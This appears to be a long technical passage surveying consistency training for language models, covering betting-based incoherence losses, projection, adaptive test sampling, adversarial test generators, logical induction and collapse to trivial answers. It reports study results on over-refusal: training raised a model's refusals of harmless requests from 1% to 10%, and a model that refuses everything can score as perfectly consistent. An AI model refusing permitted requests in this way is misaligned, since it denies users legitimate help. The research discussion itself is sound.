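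The proposal also covers choices. Suppose a model has 10 coins to spend on apples and bread. When an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 8 coins and had 2 left over, so no stable preference in which more is better can explain both purchases. Andrews suggests a penalty of 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 for this. Neither this penalty nor L(p) specifies what the model ought to believe or want, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model can have terrible beliefs and goals.

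The solution also gives the gradient of L(p). If the best b is unique, the slope with respect to pᵢ is −bᵢ, so training lowers the prices of the tickets that the bettor sells and raises the prices of those the bettor buys. The slope stays the same size however small the violation gets, so steps of fixed size eventually overshoot, but squaring L(p) fixes this. An answer that is not part of the best combination of bets gets no gradient in that step, even if it is inconsistent with something else.

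Large tests are also expensive. Twenty logically unrelated events have 2²⁰ possible outcomes, more than a million. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, therefore limits the bettor to combinations of two or three statements. A limit of this kind misses some contradictions. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl each vote yes or no, and a model gives probability 0.9 to each of these statements:

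- "Ann and Bob will vote differently."
- "Bob and Carl will vote differently."
- "Ann and Carl will vote differently."

Any two of the statements can both be true, so every test of two statements passes. The three can't all be true, so their probabilities should never add up to more than 2, but here they add up to 2.7.

### Why consistency can improve accuracy

The best argument for training on consistency is that for any inconsistent set of answers, there is a consistent set with a lower squared error, whatever turns out to be true. This argument, too, goes back to de Finetti. Predd and colleagues developed it further in 2009, and Dragonevskiy restates it for squared error.

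On a graph, the forecaster's two answers are the point (0.7, 0.5). Consistent answers lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the truth is at one end of that line. The nearest consistent point is (0.6, 0.4), and finding it is called projection. The path from the original point to the projected one meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the projected point is closer to both ends.

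| | Squared error at (0.7, 0.5) | Squared error at (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| A does not happen | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The error falls by 0.02 either way, which is the square of the distance moved (0.1² + 0.1²). For larger tests, let q be the answers, π(q) the nearest consistent answers and w the outcome. Then

‖π(q) − w‖² ≤ ‖q − w‖² − ‖q − π(q)‖²

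This result is strong because it holds without anyone knowing whether A happens. But it applies to the summed error, and individual answers can get worse. If A happens, the squared error of the first answer rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while that of the second falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Someone who only asks about A therefore has no guarantee of a smaller error. The gain is also small for small violations, since it shrinks with their square.

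Projection can lower the squared error and still leave fewer answers on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a true statement gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.25 in another. Projection moves both to 0.40, which lowers the summed squared error from 0.765 to 0.72 but makes both answers wrong, when one had been right. Dragonevskiy found something similar when projecting the answers of an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

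Gradient descent doesn't perform this projection. The hand-worked step took the forecaster from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.682, 0.475). If A doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.7408 after the step, slightly more than the 0.74 before it. The step pointed in a slightly wrong direction because the curve that converts logits into probabilities has different slopes at 0.7 and 0.5.

Shared weights can make the deviation much larger. In a real network, an update changes weights that influence both answers, and how far each answer moves depends on how sensitive it is to those weights. If "not A" is much more sensitive, training may end near (0.7, 0.3), which is consistent but has a squared error of 0.98 if A doesn't happen. The same update also moves the answers to questions outside the test, which the theorem doesn't cover. A trainer can at least get the target right by computing the projected answers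 first and fine-tuning the model towards 0.6 and 0.4 as pseudo-labels, but this still affects the answers to other questions.

### How much weight to give consistency

The effect of λ, the weight on the consistency loss, is easy to calculate if the anchor is closeness to the original answers. Minimising

(y₁ − 0.7)² + (y₂ − 0.5)² + λ(y₁ + y₂ − 1)²

leaves a violation of 0.2/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.5 the answers settle at 0.65 and 0.45, halfway to the projection, and with λ = 10 the violation is below 0.01. However large λ gets, the answers never go past 0.6 and 0.4.

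Real anchors can conflict with consistency. Dragonevskiy argues that this can happen even with a strong model and plentiful data. Suppose two authors write equally often, one asserting A and the other denying it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. The best prediction of the text that follows then gives "A" a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Both predictions are accurate for the texts, so more data wouldn't correct them. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about A, so the two predictions are inconsistent as answers to users. Moving both to 0.5 fixes that but raises the average text-prediction loss on this claim from 0.611 to 0.693. How much of the gap between the two answers remains after training depends on λ.

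Li and colleagues chose the weight λ by accuracy on held-out labelled data. For their unlabelled caption pairs, the best λ was 0.00001 when BERT had only 1% of the labels and 0.1 when it had all the labels. The number of caption pairs was fixed at 100,000, so with few labels a larger λ would have let the captions outweigh the labelled examples. Larger values clearly reduced accuracy. With no labels, the consistency losses could push every answer to "neutral".

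Dragonevskiy's training experiments, reported in a single-author preprint without outside peer review, show how much the results depend on which statements the anchor covers. The main loss trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer questions about real-world facts. The consistency loss was a bettor's guaranteed profit on two kinds of pair: a statement with its negation, and a statement in two formats, one Russian and one English. In the first experiment, with λ = 1, the median violation on negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a control trained on the facts alone. But two of the four runs sacrificed knowledge for this consistency and scored no better than chance on questions that required the model to chain facts together. Some of the collapsed answers were at 0.5, while others were extreme and agreed with each other but bore no relation to the truth.

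The main loss already contained labelled facts, so the model did have an anchor of a kind. For the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a squared-error term that tied the statements inside the tests to their known truth values, and lowered λ to 0.3 in the main version. A further version kept the new term and dropped the betting loss:

| Loss used in training | Negation, median profit | Two formats, mean profit |
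|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and labels on test statements | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, labels on test statements and betting loss | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The labels alone helped with negation, as expected, since they teach the model that a claim is true and its negation false. They did not improve agreement between the two formats, so that improvement came from the betting loss. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with all three parts and 83.2% with facts only. Eight of ten runs met a stability criterion set in advance. Four runs with λ back at 1 also kept their accuracy, which suggests that the new labels mattered more than the smaller λ. However, from the second experiment on, Dragonevskiy also kept the checkpoint with the best held-out score from each run, which may have rescued some runs that would otherwise have collapsed.

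The settings didn't carry over to a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed. Either halving λ to 0.15 or raising the weight on the labels from 0.5 to 0.8 avoided this, but Dragonevskiy ran each change only twice. A trainer should expect to choose λ again for every model, based on accuracy on labelled questions, since a collapsed model can have an excellent consistency score.

### When the outputs are text

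Backpropagation needs every step from the weights to the loss to be differentiable. This holds if the trainer reads a probability from the model's output layer, such as the probability that its first word will be "yes". It fails if the model writes "0.7" or a paragraph of advice, because picking a word is a discrete choice. The same problem arises at the checker, which may be another language model that gives its verdict as text.

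Reinforcement learning gets round this with policy gradients, which differentiate only the log-probabilities of the model's outputs. If r is the reward for a pair of outputs y₁ and y₂ that the model produced separately for inputs x₁ and x₂, then

gradient of the expected reward = average of r × (∇ log p(y₁ | x₁) + ∇ log p(y₂ | x₂))

The trainer has to estimate this average from a limited number of samples, which makes the gradient noisy.

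Comparing samples with each other reduces the noise. Suppose the forecaster's most probable written answer for "not A" is 0.5, and the trainer samples four answers for A: 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the reward is minus the violation, the rewards are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and their average is −0.15. The update makes the two answers with above-average rewards (0.6 and 0.5) more probable and the other two less probable. If all four samples had been the same, the model would have learned nothing. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues use this kind of comparison. They fix the model's most probable answer to one prompt and score several answers to the other prompt against it.

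If a forecaster answers "yes" or "no" instead of writing probabilities, a consistency reward favours certainty whether or not the model has reason to be certain, as majority-vote rewards also do. Suppose the forecaster says "yes" to A 70% of the time and to "not A" 50% of the time, and the checker passes a pair of answers if they differ. The chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. Changing the 70% has no effect on this chance, so the gradient falls entirely on the second answer. Even at 60% and 40%, which add up to 1, the pass rate is only 52%, and the model can reach 100% only by always saying "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A forecaster that writes its probabilities down avoids this, because it can write 0.6 and 0.4 every time and pass.

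A simpler method is to filter out the inconsistent answers and fine-tune on the rest. In the yes/no example, the surviving pairs are "yes, no" with probability 0.35 and "no, yes" with probability 0.15. In these pairs, A gets a "yes" 70% of the time and "not A" 30% of the time, so a model that learns to reproduce them becomes consistent after one round. A second round raises the 70% to 84%, and a third raises it to 97%. The model gets no new evidence about A between rounds, so if its initial tendency was mistaken, repeated filtering would make it more confident in the mistake.

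Besides the coin experiment, Pres and colleagues applied policy gradients to rules in plain language. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles a category of requests, such as those that elicit hate speech, and separately gave it requests from that category. A jury of language models scored whether each response followed the stated rule. The researchers could then update the rules, the responses or both.

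Updating the rules made them much better predictors of behaviour. Another language model read each rule and wrote a request that Llama should refuse according to that rule. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after. Updating the responses instead reduced the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%, a considerable drawback for an assistant. Updating both brought the attack success rate to 3.5% and refusals of harmless requests to 7%.

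The stated rules may not account for all of the change in the responses. Pres and colleagues also trained a comparison model whose judge scored each response without seeing a rule. On the test with newly written requests, this comparison model did slightly better than the model trained to make its responses fit its rules.

A model that claims to refuse everything and does so is perfectly consistent. To keep these runs from collapsing, Pres and colleagues added several terms, including a reward against needless refusals, and mixed in ordinary instruction data. The rules also had a trivial solution, because Llama tended to say that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, and hardly any response contradicts that principle. The prompts therefore required it to state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under which conditions.

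A trainer who can work out a consistent answer doesn't need to wait for the model to sample one. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, fine-tuned six small open models on targets built this way. They first asked each model for a probability, such as the chance that a particular student will drop out, and averaged five answers. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the same facts and the cost of each mistake, and asked for a decision. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, offering support is the better choice whenever the probability is at least 100/(100 + 1,000) = 0.091. The training target combined the model's own averaged probability with the decision that followed from it.

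These targets used no outside labels, so the probabilities were only as good as the model's original ones. When asked to answer without reasoning first, the untrained models contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. After training on targets that included the calculation, three of the larger models made this mistake in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs came in a familiar form, such as a choice about intervention or insurance. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When Yamin and colleagues left a whole class of presentations out of training, three of the six models did worse on that class than they had before training when prompted to reason step by step.

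## Choosing which tests to run at each step

A consistency test requires at least two runs of the model, so a trainer with many tests can run only a small fraction of them at each step. The easiest policy is uniform sampling, which gives every test the same chance of being chosen. This becomes wasteful once the model passes most of the tests.

### What uniform sampling misses

Suppose a battery holds 1,000 tests. The model nearly passes 980 of them, with a loss of 0.01 each, and clearly fails the other 20, with a loss of 0.5 each. The 20 hard tests contribute 10 of the total loss of 19.8, just over half. A uniform batch of 50 draws contains one hard test on average and has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 chance of containing none. In more than a third of the steps, the trainer therefore runs 50 tests and gets no signal from the hard ones.

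Adaptive sampling draws the hard tests more often. If the chance of drawing a test is proportional to its loss, each draw produces a hard test with probability 10/19.8 ≈ 0.505, so about half the batch is hard. Each hard test comes up 25 times as often as before.

Drawing tests in proportion to their loss also changes what training minimises, unless the trainer corrects for it with importance weights. The weight of test i is 1/(N × P(i)), where N is the number of tests and P(i) is the chance of drawing test i. An easy test with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of 1.98, and a hard test with a loss of 0.5 has a weight of 0.0396. Both weighted losses come to 0.0198, which is the average loss over the whole battery. The average loss of a uniform batch varies more, from 0.01 if the batch contains no hard test to 0.039 if it contains three. The weights keep the estimated average unbiased, and drawing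 hard tests more often makes it steadier.

Without the weights, the average update is proportional to Σ ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss of test i. This is the gradient of ½Σℓᵢ², so training in effect minimises the sum of the squared losses. The hard tests make up 51% of the sum of the losses but 98% of the sum of their squares, so training concentrates on them. If the loss is already a squared violation, training in effect minimises the sum of the fourth powers of the violations.

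The unweighted version may be reasonable. The average over a battery depends on how many tests of each kind someone happened to generate, and Africa and Mani count the distribution of perturbations among the choices that determine what kind of agreement training enforces. Pres and colleagues want the rule to hold on every set of related inputs, which is a reason to care more about the worst cases than the average. But invalid tests also tend to be among the worst cases, so a trainer who drops the weights needs a battery with fewer invalid tests.

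### Fixed shares for each family

The least compute-intensive way to improve on uniform sampling is to give each test family a share of the batch, draw a family according to those shares, and then draw a test uniformly from that family. This method requires no scores.

Suppose a battery has 90,000 paraphrase tests, 9,000 negation tests and 1,000 tests of Bayes' rule, because paraphrases are the easiest to generate. If each step samples 50 tests uniformly, a test of Bayes' rule appears only about once every two steps. If each family gets an equal share of the batch, about 17 tests come from each. Equal shares also remove the need to compare violations across families, which may measure them on different scales.

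The shares stay fixed as the model improves, so a family that it has mastered keeps its third of the batch. Tests in small families also repeat often. Each test of Bayes' rule comes up about 167 times in 10,000 steps, and the model may learn those particular questions instead of the rule. A trainer who raises the share of a small family should therefore write more tests for it.

### Sampling by the last known loss

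To sample in exact proportion to the current losses, the trainer would have to run all 1,000 tests in order to choose 50 of them. It is cheaper to store each test's loss from its last run and sample by that. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, developed this method for programs that learn video games by replaying stored moves. Applied to a consistency battery, it works as follows:

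1. Give every new test the highest score in the battery, so that it runs soon.
2. Draw a batch with probabilities P(i) = sᵢ^α / Σ sₖ^α, where sᵢ is the stored score of test i.
3. Run these tests and replace their scores with the new losses, plus a small constant so that no score is zero.
4. Multiply each loss by (1/(N × P(i)))^β, divide by the largest such weight and update the model.

With α = 0 the sampling is uniform, and with α = 1 it is proportional to the scores. The exponent β sets how much of the bias the weights remove. If the scores are up to date, training in effect minimises the sum of the losses, each raised to the power 1 + α(1 − β). Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training. With these settings, consistency training would start with a power of 1.36, which emphasises the worst failures, and finish with a power of 1, which gives the ordinary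 average.

In the video games, the score of a move was the gap between the value the network had predicted and the value the next step implied. Schaul and colleagues compared this method with uniform replay on 49 Atari games. It improved the results on 41 of them and raised the median game score from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%. With a stronger learning algorithm, the median over 57 games rose less, from 111% to 128%.

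They also ran a preliminary experiment on images of handwritten digits, which is closer to consistency training. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 and left the test set unchanged. Prioritised sampling without weights found the neglected cases using no information about the imbalance, and it came close to the test error of a network trained with the losses of the rare digits multiplied by 100 to correct for it. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies prioritised sampling to training language models, starting from the same formulas for P(i) and the weights.

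If a test's score is out of date, it can hide the model's forgetting. Suppose a test's loss falls to 0.0001 while the scores still add up to 19.8. With α = 1 and batches of 50, the trainer draws the test only once in about 4,000 steps. Updates for other tests may raise its loss between draws, but its stored score stays at 0.0001. When the trainer draws it again, its full importance weight is 198. If its loss has risen to 0.5, this one draw counts as much as 5,000 typical draws.

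Drawing a fifth of every batch uniformly solves both problems, because each test then runs at least once in 100 steps on average and no weight can exceed 5. Schaul and colleagues suggest another remedy, a staleness bonus that raises a test's score the longer it goes without being run.

Invalid tests cause more trouble, because a model that answers correctly keeps failing them. Suppose 10 of the 20 hard tests are invalid. At first they take up 25% of the draws, but if training reduces the loss on every valid test to 0.001, they take up 83%. Noisy tests have a milder effect of the same kind. A model that writes its answers may fail a test by bad luck, and the high score causes that test to be drawn again soon. A lucky pass can also delay the next draw of a test that exposes a real fault in the model.

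Sampling by a test's rank instead of its loss limits the influence of extreme scores. Schaul and colleagues also tried sampling by how much the error had changed since the last replay, which should filter out cases where training can't reduce the error. It did no better in preliminary experiments, but they note that their games contained little randomness. If a test's loss hasn't fallen after ten appearances, a consistency trainer can also remove it from the battery until somebody checks whether it is valid.

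### When random sampling does as well

The closest parallel to adaptive consistency testing comes from physics. A physics-informed neural network learns a function, such as the temperature at each place and time, from a differential equation that the function must satisfy. Each point in space and time is a test, and the violation there, called the residual, is how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation. Known values at the edges of the region and at the starting time serve as the anchor.

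These networks can have a few hard tests among many easy ones. Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Importance of Sampling in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, found that when training fails, very high residuals often occupy very narrow regions. A popular remedy is RAD, short for residual-based adaptive distribution. According to *RL-PINNs* (2025), it samples points with a density proportional to

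residual / average residual + 1

The two terms carry equal weight overall, so half of the points follow the residuals and half are drawn uniformly. In the battery of 1,000 tests, about 26% of a batch chosen this way would be hard tests. The paper that proposed RAD compared ten sampling methods on six problems, in more than 6,000 training runs, and found that RAD gave better accuracy with fewer points.

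A newer comparison reached a different result. von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026), in *PINNeval*, argue that earlier studies often tested sampling methods inside weak training set-ups. They used a stronger optimiser, drew 8,192 new points at every step and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They compared uniform random sampling with four adaptive methods, including RAD and LAS, which moves points towards high residuals by a partly random walk. The table gives each method's median error divided by that of random sampling, so numbers above 1 are worse:

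| Equation | LAS | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Wave | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Rayleigh–Taylor | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Heat | 0.61 | 5.2 |

The other two adaptive methods also did worse than random sampling on all four equations. Von Bargen and colleagues caution that they ran every adaptive method with its original settings, which its designers had chosen for other optimisers. The number of points probably matters too. If the hard region covers 2% of the space, about 164 of 8,192 random points fall in it at every step. In a batch of 50 language tests, only one does on average, so someone training a language model has more to gain from adaptive sampling. Even so, the result is a good reason to tune the rest of the training first and to compare any sampler with uniform draws from the same battery.

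*Energy Dissipation Rate Guided Adaptive Sampling for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a point can also have a small residual but a large error. A greedy method that adds only the points with the largest residuals never selects such a point, while RAD sometimes does. The equivalent in a consistency battery is two answers that are consistent with each other but both badly wrong. Running that test again does nothing, because its loss is zero. The mistake shows up only if the claim also appears in another test, which is another reason to keep some uniform draws. *OpenPINN/PINO* (2026) lists disagreement between several networks as a sampling signal that doesn't depend on the residual. A trainer could copy this by fine-tuning several models separately and running the tests on which their answers differ.

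### Searching for an input that fails

Samplers can only choose among tests that already exist. In earlier work, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan applied logical rules only to the training data and found that the rules had little effect. They explain in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (2024) that the data didn't necessarily contain enough violations to learn from, so they began to search for violations outside it.

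For a network that takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image, the search can use gradients:

1. Choose the region in which the rule must hold, for instance all images whose pixels differ from a given image by at most 16/255 of the full range.
2. Start at a point in the region and compute the violation there.
3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the violation with respect to the input and move the input a small step in the direction that raises the violation.
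4. If the input has left the region, move it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then add the violation at the final point to the training loss and update the weights.

This is projected gradient ascent. Ten rounds of search add about ten forward and backward passes per test, so it takes much more compute than choosing from a list.

In *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used this search to train the controller of a small gliding drone. If the drone is just above its intended path and pitching down fast, the controller must make it pitch up. A network that learned from data alone satisfied this rule 0% of the time. After training with the search, the network scored 100% on one measure of the rule and between 92% and 95% on a stricter one, depending on how they translated the rule into a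 loss. Its ordinary prediction error more than tripled but remained small.

Failing to find an input that breaks the rule doesn't prove that the rule holds everywhere. In a second experiment, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network to recognise the visible faces of dice without reporting two opposite faces together. After training, they ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in the region breaks the rule. With one standard translation of the rule, the network satisfied the rule on 100% of the test images, but the verifier confirmed it in none of the 49 cases counted. With a smoother translation of their own, the verifier confirmed the rule in all 66 cases counted.

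Text makes this search harder because there is no small step from one word to the next. In *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, Minervini and Riedel (2018) searched by editing sentences instead. They worked with models that classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Starting from ordinary sentences, their program changed a word, deleted a phrase or inserted a phrase from elsewhere. It looked for edits that increased the violation and used a language model to rule out implausible sentences. It then added these violations to the ordinary training loss.

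The rules included the symmetry of contradiction and the transitivity of entailment. Before this training, the three models broke the symmetry rule in 10%, 17% and 46% of the cases where it applied, and a small edit could raise a violation from 0.00 to 0.99. To measure the effect of training, Minervini and Riedel picked the test pairs with the largest violations, added each pair in reverse order and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. These are the accuracies of DAM, one of the three models:

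| Test pairs | Ordinary training | With adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| 100 worst pairs for DAM | 47.4% | 83.3% |
| 100 worst pairs for ESIM | 55.7% | 71.4% |
| 100 worst pairs for cBiLSTM | 81.5% | 93.0% |

The second row overstates the benefit, because Minervini and Riedel selected those pairs based on the ordinary DAM's failures. A different model would tend to do better on them even without consistency training, and the ordinary ESIM scored 72.4%. The last two rows are fairer because they use pairs selected by other models' failures, and the improvement there is still 12 to 16 percentage points. However, the comparison models had no consistency loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the search and how much would have come from the same loss on randomly chosen sentences.

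Minervini and Riedel's rules also suit this kind of search unusually well. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, whatever the sentences are, so an edit can't make the test invalid. One of their edits produced a silly sentence about a dog hosting an event, but the rule still held. A search through paraphrases can make the test invalid. Changing "by 2035" to "after 2035", for example, changes the meaning and would produce a large violation, which a program that looks only for violations would count as a success. Trainers should therefore use automatic search only for rules that hold for every input the search can reach, such as the symmetries of a chessboard.

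### Training a second model to write tests

A second language model can learn to write tests that the first one fails. This generator can produce more varied text than a program that edits one word at a time, but it is the most expensive option. A round of training has five steps:

1. The generator writes candidate tests for a given rule, such as claims with their negations.
2. A checker rejects the invalid ones.
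3. The first model answers the remaining tests. The generator's reward is the violation, and a rejected test earns nothing.
4. Policy gradients make the rewarded tests more probable, while the consistency loss trains the first model to pass them.
5. The trainer stores the tests and mixes old ones into later batches.

Physics-informed networks have simpler methods for choosing test points. *OpenPINN/PINO* includes methods in which a second network learns where to place the points, and *RL-PINNs* uses reinforcement learning to do this. One reason *RL-PINNs* gives is that choosing points by their current residuals oversamples local features at the expense of the whole solution.

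A learned generator can have the same fault. Suppose the forecaster's worst weakness is double negatives, with a violation of 0.4, while long conditional questions give 0.3. A generator that maximises its reward will write only double negatives, changing just the names and dates. Once the forecaster has learned to handle them, the generator moves on to conditional questions, and the forecaster may forget how to handle double negatives. Dividing the reward by the number of similar tests in the batch encourages variety, because a second double negative then gets a reward of only 0.2, less than the 0.3 for a conditional question. Storing old tests prevents the cycle, and Schaul and colleagues mention the same precaution for replay memories.

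The checker has to be much better when the generator is rewarded for the model's failures than when the battery is fixed. Even a few invalid tests can account for many of a good model's failures, and rewarding the generator for those failures makes similar tests more likely after each update. The trainer should therefore audit the tests that earn the highest rewards as well as a random sample.

### Two theories of adaptive testing

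Two mathematical theories describe what a predictor can achieve when testers keep looking for its failures. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the same idea as the betting measure, but its bettors have limited computing power and the list of statements is infinite.

Their predictor gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises them every day. Each probability is again a price, here for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The bettors, or traders, are programs that compute their trading strategies in polynomial time, which roughly means efficiently. A separate deductive process keeps proving theorems. The predictor is a logical inductor if no such trader can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

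Suppose the market prices both "this program outputs 0 on input n" and "this program outputs 1 on input n" at 0.8, for one value of n after another. The program can't output both, so a trader who sells one share of each receives 1.6 and pays out at most 1, for a profit of at least 0.6. If the market made this mistake forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it. It can stop before anyone has run the program on those inputs.

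Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm meets this criterion. In the limit, its probabilities are consistent with the laws of logic, so if one sentence implies another, the first never ends up with the higher probability. The algorithm also learns statistical patterns. If there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it eventually gives each one about a 10% probability of being a 7. The result is encouraging for a trainer because no single tester has to check everything. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

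Multicalibration gives a guarantee after a limited number of corrections. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, it rains on 70% of the days when the forecast is 0.7. Multicalibration requires this to hold, up to a small tolerance, within every group in a chosen collection, such as coastal towns or winter days. During training, an auditor looks for a group and a forecast value where the average outcome differs too much from the forecast, and the trainer moves those forecasts to the average outcome. They repeat this until the auditor finds no more failures.

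Suppose a model makes 10,000 rain forecasts and says 0.7 on 1,000 of them. It rains on 700 of those 1,000 days, which matches the forecast overall, but 200 of the forecasts are for coastal towns, where it rains on only half of the days. The auditor reports this group, and the trainer changes those 200 forecasts from 0.7 to 0.5. The mean squared error over all 10,000 forecasts falls by the group's share of the forecasts times the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008.

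The process has to end because each correction lowers the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero. If the auditor reports only groups that contain at least 2% of the forecasts and are off by at least 0.1, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002, so a model that starts with an error of 0.2 needs at most 1,000 corrections. The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, and finding a failing group can be hard. The trainer also needs enough data for the corrections to hold on new cases.

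Both theories depend on information from outside the predictor, which a pure consistency battery lacks. This information is theorems from the deductive process in one theory and weather outcomes in the other.

A weaker version of the counting argument still works without outcomes. Suppose the answers sit in a table where the trainer can change each one separately, and the trainer repairs every failed negation or implication test by moving the answers to the nearest consistent ones. By the projection result, each repair lowers the summed squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, whatever the truth is. For 100 answers, that error is at most 100, so at most 10,000 repairs can move the answers by 0.1 or more. This limit isn't guaranteed for a real network, because its answers share weights.

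Even in the table, the process ends with answers that nearly agree but can still be wrong. A multicalibration auditor with enough resolved questions would detect if claims with a forecast of 0.02 came true much more often than 2% of the time. To catch that error, the trainer has to add questions with known outcomes.

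## Consistency losses and self-supervised learning: ruling out trivial answers

Self-supervised learning trains a model on targets that come from unlabelled data or from the model itself. Language models do most of their learning this way, by predicting the next word of recorded text. Consistency training also works without labels, but its targets come from the model's own outputs, which makes it much easier for the model to get a low loss without learning anything.

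### Where the target comes from

In next-word prediction, the target is a word that somebody wrote. Suppose half the sentences in a set end in "hot" and half in "cold", and the earlier words always show which. A model that ignores the earlier words and gives each ending a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 per sentence. A model that uses the earlier words can bring the loss close to zero, so training moves away from the constant answer.

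Many image methods instead compare two views of one input. The trainer makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it in two ways, and a network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called a representation. The loss is low when the two representations are similar. Each copy's target is therefore the network's own output for the other copy, so a network that produces the same numbers for every photograph achieves the lowest possible loss.

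Most consistency tests resemble this comparison of two views. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes five of the families described earlier:

- Paraphrase: 0.5 = 0.5
- Negation: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- Implication: 0.5 ≤ 0.5
- Bayes' rule: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5
- Total probability: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

This forecaster fails when a question has more than two possible outcomes. If a stock's return must fall into one of four ranges, four answers of 0.5 add up to 2 instead of 1. But the forecaster can give each range 0.25 and add these up for combinations of ranges. It then passes all the tests on the 14 events that Andrews and Sarkar used, without any information about the stock. Testing more rules of probability makes the trivial solution more elaborate but doesn't remove it, because any fixed probability distribution satisfies them all.

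Training doesn't have to end there. The consistent answers nearest to 0.7 and 0.5 are 0.6 and 0.4, which still carry information. However, the same weights produce every answer, so a change that pushes them all towards 0.5 fixes thousands of tests at once. Fixing the tests one by one would require the model to treat each claim differently.

### Labels alongside the consistency loss

The most direct remedy is to keep an ordinary loss on labelled examples. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, did this for classifiers that had few labels and many unlabelled inputs. Each update has four steps:

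1. Run the current model on every input in the batch, labelled or not, and hold its predictions fixed.
2. For each input, find the small change that alters the prediction most.
3. Measure how far the prediction for the changed input is from the fixed one, and average this over the batch.
4. Add the average to the loss on the labelled inputs and update the weights.

The fixed predictions act as "virtual" labels, so the search in the second step needs no real ones. With a quick approximation, the whole method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. Miyato and colleagues report the best results at the time on two standard image datasets with few labels, after adding a term that favours confident predictions. A related method, unsupervised data augmentation, replaces the small worst-case change with ordinary edits to the input, such as paraphrasing a text.

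Labels protect less against collapse as λ, the weight on the consistency loss, grows. Suppose half of the labelled claims are true, and an informative model has a labelled loss of 0.2 and a consistency loss of 0.1. A trivial model that answers 0.5 to everything has a labelled loss of 0.693 and a consistency loss of 0, so its total loss is 0.693 whatever λ is. The informative model's total is 0.3 with λ = 1 and 1.2 with λ = 10. The trivial model has the lower total when λ is above about 4.93. Training may still find a model with a lower total than either, but a large λ makes the trivial model harder to improve on.

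The labels also have to cover the kinds of question that appear in the tests, as Dragonevskiy's experiments suggested. Otherwise the model can learn the labelled answers and output 0.5 for the rest. Labels can also matter a great deal for image models. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) reports that an approach similar to "mean teacher", a method that works well when some images are labelled, collapsed without the classification loss.

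### Contrast and variety

Contrastive learning removes the constant solution without labels by pulling together the representations of two views of one photograph and pushing apart those of different photographs. In a common version, the model takes one view and assigns each of, say, eight other views a probability of coming from the same photograph. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right one. If all representations are identical, each candidate gets 1/8 and the loss is ln 8 = 2.08, far above the minimum. Chen and He (2020) point out in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* that such methods benefit from many unrelated images. One of them, SimCLR, needs batches of about 4,096 images to work well.

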